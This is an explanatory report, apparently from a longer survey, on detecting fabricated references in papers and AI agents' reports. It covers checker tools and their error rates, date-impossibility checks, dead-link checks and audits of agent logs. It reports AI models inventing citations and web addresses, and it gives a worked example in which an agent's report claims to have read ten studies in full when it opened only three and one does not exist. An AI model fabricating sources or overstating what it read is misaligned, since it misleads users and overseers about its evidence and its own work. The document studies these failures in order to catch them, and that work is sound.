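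Some references cannot be checked this way, so an intermediate verdict is useful. *RefVerifier* (2026) labels an unpublished manuscript "unvalidatable" and uses "suspicious" only for problems such as a title and author list that do not match.

A person has to settle the unclear cases. For *Testing Our Foundations*, software flagged 464 references as possibly fabricated. Researchers searched for each one by hand, and a second reviewer checked those without a credible record. Only 30, about 6 per cent, were hallucinated. The researchers required positive evidence of false information as well as a failed search. For example, one reference placed an article on pages 36 to 42 of a 2020 conference's proceedings, but no article in that volume begins on page 36. Such evidence is much stronger than a missing database record because it shows that the work is not at the cited location.

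### How CiteAudit performs on clean and messy references

*CiteAudit* combines a checking system with a set of test references. The system first compares a reference with a store of works it has already verified and accepts it if one is similar enough. Otherwise it searches Google, reads the top results and has a language model judge whether the details match. If the reference fails, the system runs a slower search of Google Scholar, publishers' pages and other scholarly sources. If it fails again, the system labels it fake, and there is no category for uncertain cases.

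The CiteAudit team built the first test set from 3,586 unaltered references and 2,500 false ones, which they made by altering real references. For example, they replaced technical terms in titles, added nonexistent co-authors and changed years. The second set contains 467 false and 2,889 genuine references from real manuscripts and public scholarly records. The team labelled these by hand with the help of web searches. The table compares CiteAudit with two language models and GPTZero, a commercial service that detects AI-written text and checks citations.

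| System | False references caught, altered set (%) | Genuine ones wrongly flagged, altered set (%) | False references caught, real-world set (%) | Genuine ones wrongly flagged, real-world set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1 | 3.8 | 95.1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 47.7 |
| GPTZero | 72.4 | 17.4 | 72.4 | 47.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 93.8 | 74.7 | 26.2 |

CiteAudit's precision fell from 94.7 per cent on the altered set to 74.9 per cent on the real-world set. Most of this drop occurred because false references made up 41 per cent of the altered set but only 14 per cent of the real-world set. This difference alone would have lowered precision to about 80 per cent, even if CiteAudit's error rates had stayed the same.

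The team argues that the altered references resemble real-world false ones, because GPTZero caught the same share of false references in both sets. However, GPTZero wrongly flagged 17 per cent of genuine references in the altered set and 47 per cent in the real-world set, while GPT-5.2's rate rose from zero to 48 per cent. The genuine references in the altered set were clean database entries, whereas references in real manuscripts have missing details and unusual formatting. A test on clean entries can therefore badly underestimate false alarms.

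### CiteTracer's 12 outcomes

CiteTracer sorts references into 12 categories under three verdicts:

| Verdict | Categories |
|---|---|
| Real | Exact match; harmless formatting difference; author list shortened with "et al." |
| Potential | Nickname or variant spelling of a name; non-academic source, such as a blog post; minor detail that no database records |
| Hallucinated | Wrong title; wrong authors; wrong venue; wrong year; wrong identifier; wrong minor detail, such as page numbers |

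"Hallucinated" is much broader here than "fabricated" because it includes citations of real papers with the wrong year. Authors can use the categories to see what to correct, which they couldn't do with a verdict of "fake".

CiteTracer looks for evidence in its own store of verified references, then at any web address or DOI in the reference, then in eight scholarly sources, and finally on the open web. It stops as soon as the evidence supports the verdict "real". Fixed rules first compare the reference's fields with the evidence. A language model then examines any cases the rules cannot settle and passes each to one of three specialised judges, one for each verdict. When Li, Lin and Ma replaced the three judges with a single general one, the system's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for uncertain cases fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100.

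For the main test, a language model altered real references in controlled ways, and 2,450 of the resulting 3,100 entries passed quality checks. Given BibTeX files, CiteTracer recognised 1,154 of the 1,156 hallucinated references and wrongly flagged 34 of the 1,023 real ones (3.3 per cent) as hallucinated. Given PDFs, it wrongly flagged about twice that share of real references, 6.8 per cent, because PDFs are harder to read.

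Li, Lin and Ma also tested CiteTracer on 957 references that conference chairs had identified as fabricated, 807 of them from submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR. It labelled 929 "hallucinated" and 28 "potential". The set contains no genuine references, so it can't be used to measure a false-positive rate. It also leaves out any fabrications that the chairs missed, which may be harder to detect.

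The broad definition affects comparisons with other tools. Hallucinator caught only 24 per cent of the false references in the BibTeX test. Its creators deliberately left out checks on years and venues, because papers often appear first as preprints and conferences go by several names.

### Five tools on the same references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five freely available tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 problematic and 71 genuine.

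| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Genuine references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47 |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the genuine ones. HalluCiteChecker raised fewer false alarms but missed almost half of the problematic references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) designed HalluCiteChecker to run in seconds on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. It uses local copies of three databases, which mainly cover computer science and related fields.

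HalRef flagged 73 per cent of the problematic references and 75 per cent of the genuine ones, so in this test its flags were no use for telling them apart. Its PDF reader is built for the layout of one family of computational linguistics conferences, which may explain part of the failure.

### What a flag is worth when fabrication is rare

About a third of the references in this test were problematic. Fabrication is much rarer in ordinary papers. According to Badalova and Mayr, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that 0.39 per cent of references in arXiv papers from 2025 do not exist.

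Suppose that RefChecker examines 10,000 references, of which 0.4 per cent are fabricated, and that its error rates are the same as in the test:

- Of the 40 fabricated references, it flags 32/33, or about 39.
- Of the 9,960 genuine references, it flags 36/71, or about 5,050.
- Of the roughly 5,089 flags, 39 are correct, or 0.8 per cent.

Someone would have to check about 130 flagged references to find one fabrication. The other four tools also have very low precision, between 0.4 per cent for HalRef and 0.9 per cent for Hallucinator.

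The test set is too small to give exact error rates. If the 71 genuine references were a random sample, RefChecker's actual false-positive rate could plausibly be from 39 to 62 per cent. Even at 39 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent of flags would be correct. But the references came from only three documents, so the uncertainty is larger than this range implies.

The calculation also mixes two definitions of a bad reference. Badalova and Mayr's problematic references include real papers cited with the wrong authors, venue or DOI, whereas the 0.4 per cent covers only works that do not exist. Wrong details are more common than invented works, so more of the flagged references would contain real errors than the calculation suggests. The test also doesn't show how often RefChecker catches wholly invented works.

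A flag from RefChecker can be a minor warning or a verdict of likely fabrication. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports running it on 26 references from the paper's own bibliography, with the web search for fabrication switched off. It issued 19 warnings, all caused by harmless differences, such as those between a preprint and its published version. When Russinovich and colleagues used RefChecker to scan the proceedings of four major computer science conferences, they usually found that fewer than 1 per cent of references were likely hallucinations. The figures could not have been so low if RefChecker had judged half of the genuine references to be likely fabrications. The 51 per cent false-positive rate therefore probably doesn't apply to its strictest verdict, at least in a field that databases cover well.

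*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found the same problem in a larger test of 12 language models and a simple DOI check on genuine and false references. False-positive rates ranged from 4 to 70 per cent. The best of these checkers missed more than half of the false references, and if 2 per cent of references were false, only about 16 per cent of those it flagged would be false.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Kim and colleagues built a two-stage system in which a rule-based program handles the clear cases and a language model checks the rest. It caught 99 per cent of false references and wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of genuine ones. They warn that this is a best case, because they developed the program alongside the test. If this system re-examined RefChecker's 5,089 flags, and its mistakes were independent of RefChecker's, about 225 references would remain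 for a person to check. About 38 of them would be fabricated and 187 genuine, so precision would rise from 0.8 to 17 per cent.

Two checkers' mistakes are rarely independent, because both may search the same databases and miss the same obscure book. If the second system repeated one in five of RefChecker's false alarms, about 1,010 genuine references would still be flagged as fabricated, and precision would be below 4 per cent. A second check is therefore most useful if it uses different evidence, such as a library catalogue or the journal's own table of contents.

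More searching can increase false alarms if the software interprets the results badly. Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five database lookups per reference. It caught 97 per cent of false references, up from 84 per cent, but also flagged 48 per cent of genuine ones, up from 41 per cent. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although real papers are often missing from individual databases. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if none of the databases has it or its details contradict a record.

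Flags are more informative when an agent writes references from memory. If a fifth of those references were fabricated, RefChecker's error rates in the small test imply that 32 per cent of flags would be correct. With a good search tool, fabrication becomes rare and an even larger share of flags are false.

### Where the databases mislead

Databases of research papers cover books poorly, so HaRC, another checking tool, also searches Open Library, a catalogue of books, by title or ISBN. Stringhini and Blackburn found that technical reports were often missing from every database they used, and that no online index covered some publishers in law and the social sciences. Hallucinator searches the web for such works and labels any it finds "found on the Web" to show that this is weaker evidence than a scholarly record. İlter's software was inconclusive on 1,780 of 5,514 references and could not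 distinguish works that no database lists from works that do not exist.

Works in languages other than English cause further problems. Databases often lack regional journals, and the spelling of an author's name can vary depending on how it was converted to the Latin alphabet. A reference may give an English translation of a title that the database stores in the original language. The two titles then share few letters, and the matching rule rejects a genuine reference.

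A reference can be correct even when it doesn't match the publisher's record. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the reference in the published PDF was correct, and the publisher's digital copy of it had introduced the discrepancy. Language models can also raise false alarms when they check references, because many tend to flag papers published after their training cut-off as suspicious.

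A database can also be unavailable. OpenAlex was down on a conference deadline day when Stringhini and Blackburn were using Hallucinator, and other services limit how many searches a program can make. If software treats a failed search as a missing record, it will flag genuine works. Google Scholar has the widest coverage, but it blocks automated searches. Hallucinator therefore gives the user a Google Scholar link for every suspect reference.

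The opposite error occurs when a database lists a work that does not exist. An invented reference can appear in Google Scholar as a "[CITATION]" entry, and a checker that accepts any matching title will then verify it. CiteAudit and CiteTracer both store the references they have verified, so once either system accepts an invented work, it can approve later references to that work without searching again.

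## Checking whether the dates are possible

A reference can match a real record and still be impossible, because the work may have come out after the text that cites it. A date check compares P, the earliest day any version of the work was public, with W, the day the writer finished the text. The reference is impossible if P is later than W.

A checker often knows these dates only roughly. If a record gives just the year 2026, P could be any day from 1 January to 31 December. The safe procedure is to flag a reference only if the earliest possible P comes after the latest possible W. In a report from November 2026, the checker would flag a work dated "March 2027" but not one dated "2026".

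W is easy to find for an agent because the log records when the run ended. For a human paper, the checker has to infer W from a submission date, a posted version or a date on the manuscript, any of which may be wrong.

### Five dates and their conflicts

The checker can use up to five dates: the year in the reference, the date in a database record, the date encoded in an identifier, the date the agent ran, and the task's as-of date. For example, an agent might run on 10 October 2026 with an as-of date of 31 March 2026, meaning that its task allowed only sources up to that date.

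| Conflict | Example | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| The reference's year is later than the run | The reference gives 2028 | The year is wrong or the work is forthcoming |
| The identifier is later than the run | The arXiv number begins 2701 | The identifier is false, since arXiv had issued no numbers for January 2027 |
| The identifier is later than the reference's year | The reference gives 2024, but the arXiv number begins 2607 | One of them is wrong, unless the authors posted an old paper in July 2026 |
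| The record's year differs from the reference's | The reference gives 2022 and the record 2025 | At most a metadata error |
| The record is later than the run | The work first appeared on 3 November 2026 | The agent had an advance copy, someone edited the report later, or the record is wrong; otherwise the reference is impossible |
| The record is later than the as-of date but earlier than the run | The work appeared in June 2026 | The agent broke the task's limit, but the reference is possible |

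Identifiers give the firmest evidence, because an arXiv number stays the same when the authors revise the paper. A number that begins 2413 is false whatever the date, since there is no thirteenth month. Volume numbers can also reveal impossible dates when a journal publishes one volume a year.

None of these conflicts alone shows that a work does not exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) classifies a real work cited with the wrong year as a metadata error, but counts a real title cited with another work's authors as a fabrication.

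### A 2025 announcement in a "2024" manuscript

*PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives authors feedback on draft papers and makes up to three web searches for each reference. One test manuscript, about using reasoning models to design proteins, came from Agents4Science, a conference for papers written by AI. Its bibliography listed OpenAI's "Introducing GPT-4.5", dated 2024, but the system found that OpenAI announced and released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Lin and colleagues state that the manuscript appeared in late 2024 and conclude that the dates make the citation impossible.

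The conclusion follows if the manuscript's date is right, but they give no evidence for that date, and the reference is evidence against it. The reference gives the model's correct name and calls it a research preview, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-4.5. A writer in late 2024 would have had to guess both. A later date would also fit with Agents4Science, which held its first meeting in October 2025. The writer most likely finished the manuscript after February 2025 and got the year of the announcement wrong. That would make this a metadata error in a reference to a real source.

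When P seems to fall after W, either date may be wrong. The more accurately a reference describes a later work, the more likely the text was written after its stated date. The same reasoning exposed the backdated plagiarised paper that PaperCheck described.

### Later than the task allows

Citing a work published after the as-of date breaks the task's rules, but the work can still be real, and some tasks set no such date. Mobini and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for references relevant to older papers but did not require the references to predate those papers. Their software labelled any reference with a later year a "future reference", but many of these could be real and useful follow-up studies. The model sometimes applied a date limit anyway. One of its reasoning summaries, for a paper from 2000, included the conclusion that later citations "can't be used in the original context". The comparison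 also relies on the year the model wrote, so a wrong year can make a later work look earlier or an earlier work look later.

An agent can use information from after its as-of date even if it correctly limits its searches to earlier pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the limit, and for 41 per cent, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81 and 55 per cent. The causes included updates to old pages, unreliable date labels and panels of related content. If an agent cites a sentence that was added to an old page last month, the checker has to find out when the sentence was added, because the page's original date doesn't show that.

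*OracleProto* (2026), a method for testing forecasts, defines a rule that can be applied to single passages. A search result breaks the rule if it states as fact something that happened after the date limit, but schedules and predictions are allowed. For example, a page from March may announce a conference in June but may not report who won its prizes. Even after filtering, 137 of 10,000 search results broke the rule.

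*BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of agents on recent biomedical studies, applies its date limit in every database query and then rechecks the date of every record returned. None of the 8,071 records had a date after the limit. The recheck was needed partly because databases sometimes fill in a missing month and day as 1 January. It can still miss such records. For example, a paper published in November 2026 but dated 1 January 2026 would pass a limit of 31 March 2026. The result therefore shows that the recorded dates were within the limit, which is slightly weaker than showing that the papers were published by then.

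It is also unclear how well agents obey a date limit given only in the prompt. *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a test of academic research agents, added such limits to its prompts and found that retrieval accuracy barely changed, from 25.18 to 25.27 per cent. It concludes that papers published after the cutoff had a negligible effect on its scores. But accuracy would also have stayed the same if the agents had ignored the limits, so we can't tell from this result how many later papers they cited.

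### Innocent causes and how much to tolerate

Many date conflicts have ordinary explanations, and each calls for a different tolerance.

**Online-first publication.** Journals often post an article online months before the issue it belongs to. An article posted in November 2025 may be part of a 2026 volume, and a reference can reasonably give either year. Mobini and colleagues treat a one-year difference between reference and record as a minor error and anything larger as a major one. If the record shows both dates, a checker could accept the one-year difference. It should use the online date as P.

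**Preprints.** The gap between a preprint and the published version can be longer. If a paper is posted as a preprint in 2022 and published in a journal in 2025, a reference to the preprint is correct even though its date differs from the journal's record by three years. Under a fixed one-year tolerance, this would count as a major error. *CiteAudit* ignores differences within the acceptable variation between preprint and final versions. The simplest way to apply this is to accept the year of any known version and use the earliest version's date as P.

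A scholar may cite a colleague's paper before it appears, so a checker can accept a citation dated one year after the text if it is marked "in press" or "forthcoming" and the publisher or an author confirms it. If an agent wrote the citation, the checker can also ask for the public page or user-supplied file from which the agent must have got the details. Without these checks, an agent could pass off any invented work as forthcoming.

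**Revised pages.** A web page may show an update date later than the agent's run. The checker should look for the original publication date or an archived copy, and flag the reference only if the cited passage was missing before the run. The citing text may have changed too. An arXiv paper keeps its number when it is revised, so a paper whose number begins 2403 may properly cite a work from 2025. In that case W is the date of the first version that contains the reference.

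**Reprints and new editions.** Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* came out in 1962, and an anniversary edition followed in 2012. A checker should accept either year and use 1962 as P, unless the citation is to something new in the later edition, such as Ian Hacking's introductory essay.

If a database gives a date of 1 January, the checker should read it as "some time that year" unless another source confirms the day. The checker should not use the date a record entered a database as P, because Kim and colleagues found that Semantic Scholar, Crossref and OpenAlex take weeks or months to add new arXiv preprints. Before calling a reference impossible, the checker should confirm P with the publisher or a second source that did not copy the first.

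### Judges with old training data

A language model can make the opposite mistake when judging references and reject a genuine work published after its training cut-off. To measure how often this happens, Kim and colleagues gave 12 models 300 genuine references to machine learning papers from 2024 and 2025, mixed with 148 false ones, and asked them to judge each one without searching. They compared the results with those for papers from 2021 to 2023. The table shows seven of the models. Some of the cut-offs are Kim and colleagues' estimates.

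| Model | Training cut-off | Genuine references wrongly flagged, 2021–23 (%) | Genuine references wrongly flagged, 2024–25 (%) | False references caught, 2024–25 set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 or earlier | 14.6 | 76.3 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1 | 75.9 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | June 2025 or earlier | 55.1 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
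| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8 | 41.3 | 89.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 or earlier | 12.7 | 12.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 or earlier | 7.2 | 7.3 | 71.6 |

GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 99.3 per cent of the genuine papers from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose training data ends 11 months later, still flagged 56.8 per cent of them. The models labelled these papers "hallucinated", not "impossible", so some of the errors may have come from unfamiliar titles and authors, without any reasoning about dates.

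The Qwen model's results show that a recent cut-off is not enough to prevent the problem. The Claude models might have done better because they remembered the papers. To test this, Kim and colleagues gave three models the titles and years of 150 genuine recent papers and asked who wrote them and where they appeared. GPT-5.1 recalled none of the papers and flagged 92 per cent of them as false. Opus 4.7 recalled 29 per cent, but it also accepted 84 per cent of the rest. It seems to presume that unfamiliar papers are genuine, which may also be why it missed more than a quarter of the false references. The test might underestimate what the models remember, because a model can recognise a paper without being able to name its authors.

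Reminding models of their training cut-off had mixed results. Kim and colleagues used the prompt to tell four models to answer "uncertain" if a work might be later than their training data. GPT-5.1 stopped making false accusations, but only because it declined to judge 94 per cent of the recent references and 53 per cent of the older ones. Qwen3-235B declined to judge almost everything. The instruction had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more cautious mainly about recent works, answering "uncertain" for 49 per cent of them and 9 per cent of the older ones.

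These errors matter because invented references also tend to carry recent years, as Xu and colleagues found. A judge that relies on memory is therefore least dependable where fabrication is most common. It is safer to have ordinary software compare the dates, and to let a model reject a recent work only after a search. Simple rules can also reject genuine works. Kim and colleagues' optional first filter flags any year in the future or before 1900, which would exclude Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. They acknowledge this problem and advise relaxing the limit for older literature.

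### Recognising an impossible order and avoiding one

Models can often recognise an impossible date when asked to. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 could tell if events involving US presidents were chronologically possible, and it was right between 91 and 99.8 per cent of the time. It did less well when the earliest possible date was vague, and wrongly rejected some early uses of a technology. It is harder to tell whether a model applies the same knowledge during another task, such as writing a report.

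*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later case overruled the earlier one. The models received the full text of the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and were first asked an open question about which case or cases it overruled. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 73 per cent correctly. Some wrong answers were impossible because the case named was decided after the one that supposedly overruled it. For example, when asked about *Garland v. Washington*, a 1914 case, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham*, a 1925 case that does not appear in the opinion.

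Zhang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all 236 of these reversed claims, Qwen3-235B rejected 97.5 per cent and Flash-Lite rejected 92 per cent, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected only 63 per cent. They conclude that the models understand chronology in simple settings but fail to apply it in complicated ones.

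Flash-Lite could reject an impossible order when someone pointed it out, but it also produced one unprompted, which we might call carelessness in a person. The evidence for that is thin, because Zhang and colleagues don't report how many open answers were impossible, and rejecting a reversed claim doesn't prove that a model compared the years. Flash-Lite confirmed only 12 per cent of the claims that were in the right order, so it may have been reluctant to answer "true" at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results are more convincing, because it answered "false" to all of the reversed claims and only five of the correctly ordered ones. But the opinion states which case overruled which, so the model could have rejected the reversed claims by reading the text, without comparing the years. The one impossible answer Zhang and colleagues print is also from Flash-Lite, not from either of the models with perfect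 scores.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on a related task. China's Civil Code replaced several older laws in 2021, but the older laws still govern many disputes over earlier events. The models usually knew which version a provision came from (88 to 100 per cent correct) and generally knew the rules about when each version applies (above 80 per cent). Yet all nine scored below 25 per cent when they had to choose the right provisions for real cases under the older laws. Most of their errors came from applying the new code to old events.

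More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's score on these cases from 2 to 24 per cent, but made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. At high effort, adding a mild hint about the timing rules raised GPT-5.4's score from 24 to 42 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from about 14 to 47 per cent. These errors look more like a habit of favouring the newer law than ignorance or lack of effort. If references work the same way, telling an agent to compare each work's date with the as-of date may help more than giving it longer to think. However, Huang and colleagues studied statutes, and an agent writing a bibliography may behave differently.

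### How much a date check can catch

No published study seems to have measured how often research agents' reports contain impossible dates. *PseudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents will write pseudoscientific papers, counts an impossible or probably wrong year as one sign of a fabricated reference. It groups these years with malformed identifiers and mismatched authors, so the count is not specific to dates. Lin and colleagues call inconsistent dates a recurring failure of AI-assisted drafts, but their only example is the GPT-4.5 case.

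Kim and colleagues provide the closest thing to a rate of future-dated citations. They sorted 72 false references from three audits of published papers by type of error. Forty were wholly invented works with realistic details, and none was classed as having a future date. If the 72 were a random sample, the true share of future dates could still be as high as 4 per cent. Fifteen of the 72 had several faults and were classified by the one hardest to detect, so some of these could also have had an impossible year. Authors and reviewers may also have removed the most obvious cases before publication. Nobody has done this for an agent's unedited report, so its rate could be higher.

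Wrong but possible years seem to be more common than impossible ones. Kim and colleagues reused the ChatGPT references that Walters and Wilder had checked by hand. They set aside 34 references to real articles whose only error was a wrong volume, page or year, and none of those years was in the future.

A date check takes almost no effort and can be close to conclusive if both dates are reliable. It is strongest when an agent's report has a logged finishing time and cites an arXiv number from a later month. It is much weaker when W is a guess or P comes from a single database record. The check also catches few fabrications, because a model that invents a paper usually gives it a possible publication year. For example, the invented article attributed to Schleider, Abel and Weisz is dated 2022, so a report written in 2026 could cite it without a date conflict.

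## Checking links and the agent's own record

Bibliographic databases list few of the news stories, company pages and government statistics that research agents cite alongside scholarly papers. A link check tests whether a cited page exists. If the developer logs the agent's actions, checking the log can also reveal whether the agent opened the page.

### From a web address to a verdict

The software first sends a request to the address, and the website returns a three-digit status code. Code 200 means the site delivered a page, 404 means it has no page there, 403 means it refused access, and 429 means the visitor sent too many requests.

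If the code is 404, the software searches the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A saved copy shows that the page once existed, so the link is stale. If the archive has no copy, the address is probably invented. The free tool urlhealth applies these rules in 83 lines of code:

| Response | Archived copy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Not needed | Live |
| 404 | Yes | Stale |
| 404 | No | Probably invented |
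| Any other code, or no answer | Not checked | Unknown |

The Volkswagen URL in Fei and colleagues' example would count as probably invented if the company's site returned a 404 error and the archive had no copy.

### Rates for models from 2025 and earlier

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch released urlhealth in April 2026 with *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They first checked the links in existing answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. The answers came from two deep research agents and eight ordinary models with a search tool. The rules for this test differed slightly from urlhealth's. The researchers counted an address as broken if the connection failed or the server returned any error code except 403, and then looked for an archived copy.

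| System | Addresses | Broken, no archived copy (%) | Broken, archived copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 387 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini Search Preview | 402 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8 | 1.1 |
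| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

The third column gives the paper's headline result, that 3 to 13 per cent of addresses were probably invented. Rao and colleagues report that this test covered 53,090 addresses, but the ten systems' counts add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably includes the 13 other systems in the collection, which they left out of the analysis.

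The two deep research agents together probably invented 10.7 per cent of their addresses, against 4.8 per cent for the eight search models. The agents' average mostly reflects Gemini's agent, which supplied 73 per cent of their addresses, so it does not show that deep research agents in general invent more. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 per cent, lower than any of OpenAI's four search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that Gemini's agent may blend addresses from several retrieved pages, while OpenAI's may be restricted to pages it has visited, but they could not inspect either system to check.

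The second test covered 168,021 web addresses from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which answered experts' questions in 32 fields. Overall, 8.2 per cent were broken, ranging from 5.4 per cent in business to 11.4 per cent in theology. The researchers took the addresses from the data that each company's search tool returns, so the total may include many pages that the models never cited. A broken address in that data is more likely to come from an outdated search index than to have been invented by the model. GPT-5.1's rate also depends on how Reddit pages are counted. They made up 18 per cent of its addresses, and Reddit blocks rapid automated checks. After spot checks, the researchers counted them all as live, which gave a rate of 8.5 per cent. Counting them all as broken would raise it to 26.7 per cent.

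### Do gaps in the archive make the rates too high or too low?

Rao and colleagues call their rates of invention conservative lower bounds, but their explanations conflict. They correctly note in a footnote that the archive has missed some real pages, which then look invented. In the methods section, they claim the reverse, that gaps in the archive make invented addresses look stale. That can't happen, because an address looks stale only if the archive has a copy, so gaps can only make the rates too high.

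Their other argument concerns links that returned 403 responses, which they did not count as broken. If many of these pages were dead, the true rates would be higher. But when they opened a sample in an automated browser, 99.7 per cent of the 403 links led to working sites, so leaving them out hid very few dead links. In the same sample, 52 per cent of the links with connection errors also worked, though the main tests had counted such links as broken.

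Some errors make the rates too low. A website may return a 200 status code for any address and show its home page or a "not found" message, so an invented address looks live. The archive may also have saved an error page at an address that never had any content. The paper does not establish how often either happens.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* gives better evidence of how much the archive misses. It applied a similar check to 159,580 links that ChatGPT had cited from its own search results in real conversations, and labelled 3,190 as invented and 2,566 as stale. But a search engine returns addresses from its index, so nearly all of these pages presumably existed once. If so, the archive had missed about 55 per cent of the dead pages.

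At that ratio, OpenAI Deep Research, with 6.6 per cent of its links stale, would have another 8.2 per cent that were real but missing from the archive. That is more than the 3.5 per cent that Rao and colleagues labelled probably invented, so this agent may have invented hardly any. By the same calculation, about half of the Gemini agent's 13.3 per cent would be real, leaving roughly 7 per cent invented. These are rough estimates, because the two sets of links differ in age and subject. They suggest that the published rates are more likely too high than too low, at least for systems with many stale links.

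Newer search models have low rates of invented links even before any such correction. When the same study asked models released in 2026 the same questions, the check labelled as invented 1 of GPT-5.3-chat's 534 cited links, 6 of Grok 4.3's 4,406 and 121 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 6,790. None of these was a deep research agent, so the results don't show whether agents have improved as much.

### Letting the model check its own links

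Rao and colleagues also had three models answer 435 questions with urlhealth as a tool. The share of broken links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The claim that all three ended below 1 per cent is uncertain, because another table in the paper classes 0.6 per cent of GPT-5.1's addresses as stale and a further 1.8 per cent as probably invented. That table covers every address the model proposed, so both figures can be right only if the model dropped most of the bad ones before its final answer. The status of about 20 per cent of GPT-5.1's and Claude's addresses, and 10 per cent of Gemini's, remained unknown.

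A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but often kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds of correction. In the end, 7.5 per cent of its final links were not live. Even a model that uses the tool well can replace a dead link with a live page unrelated to the claim.

### Four classes of reference

A log check compares each reference with everything the agent's tools returned and sorts the references into four classes:

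- **Opened:** the agent requested the page or document and received it.
- **Seen only in search results:** the agent received a title, an address and perhaps a short extract, but did not open the work. A work that the agent saw mentioned on another page also belongs here.
- **Recalled from memory:** the log never mentions the work, but the work exists and the reference describes it correctly. The model presumably learned about it in training.
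- **Found nowhere:** the log never mentions the work, and neither a database search nor a link check finds it.

The software has to recognise the same work at different web addresses. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) treated a paper's abstract page and its PDF on arXiv as one document and removed tracking codes from web addresses. Matching by title also works on a large scale. *TaxoBench* (2026) compared the titles of the papers that seven agents retrieved in 504 runs with the titles of the surveys on which their tasks were based. It found 119 retrievals of the survey itself, whose reference list the agent could have copied.

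### A report with ten references

Suppose an agent writes a report on whether street trees reduce hospital admissions during heatwaves. The report begins, "We read the following ten studies in full." An investigator with the agent's complete log looks up every reference missing from it.

| Reference | What the log contains | Does the work exist? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | The full text of each | Yes | Opened |
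| 3 | The full text, from a PDF; the reference links to the abstract page | Yes | Opened |
| 4 | The publisher's page, with only the abstract | Yes | Opened |
| 5, 6 | A title and two sentences in a list of search results | Yes | Seen only in search results |
| 7 | A search result, then a failed attempt to open the page | Yes | Seen only in search results |
| 8 | A mention in the text of study 2 | Yes | Seen only in search results |
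| 9 | Nothing | Yes, and every detail is correct | Recalled from memory |
| 10 | Nothing | No database lists it, and its address returns 404 with no archived copy | Found nowhere |

The opening sentence is true of only three studies. For studies 4 to 8, it exaggerates how much the agent read. Study 9 may be a famous paper that was well covered in the model's training data, so the reference could be useful to a reader, but the agent did not read the paper while preparing the report.

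The report falsely claims that study 10 exists and that the agent read it. If a librarian later found the study in a conference volume that no database covers, the reference would turn out to be genuine, but the agent still would not have read it. The claim to have read the study is about the agent's own conduct, so a complete log can prove it false even if the databases have gaps. The log doesn't show whether the model had any indication that the claim was false, which requires other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning.

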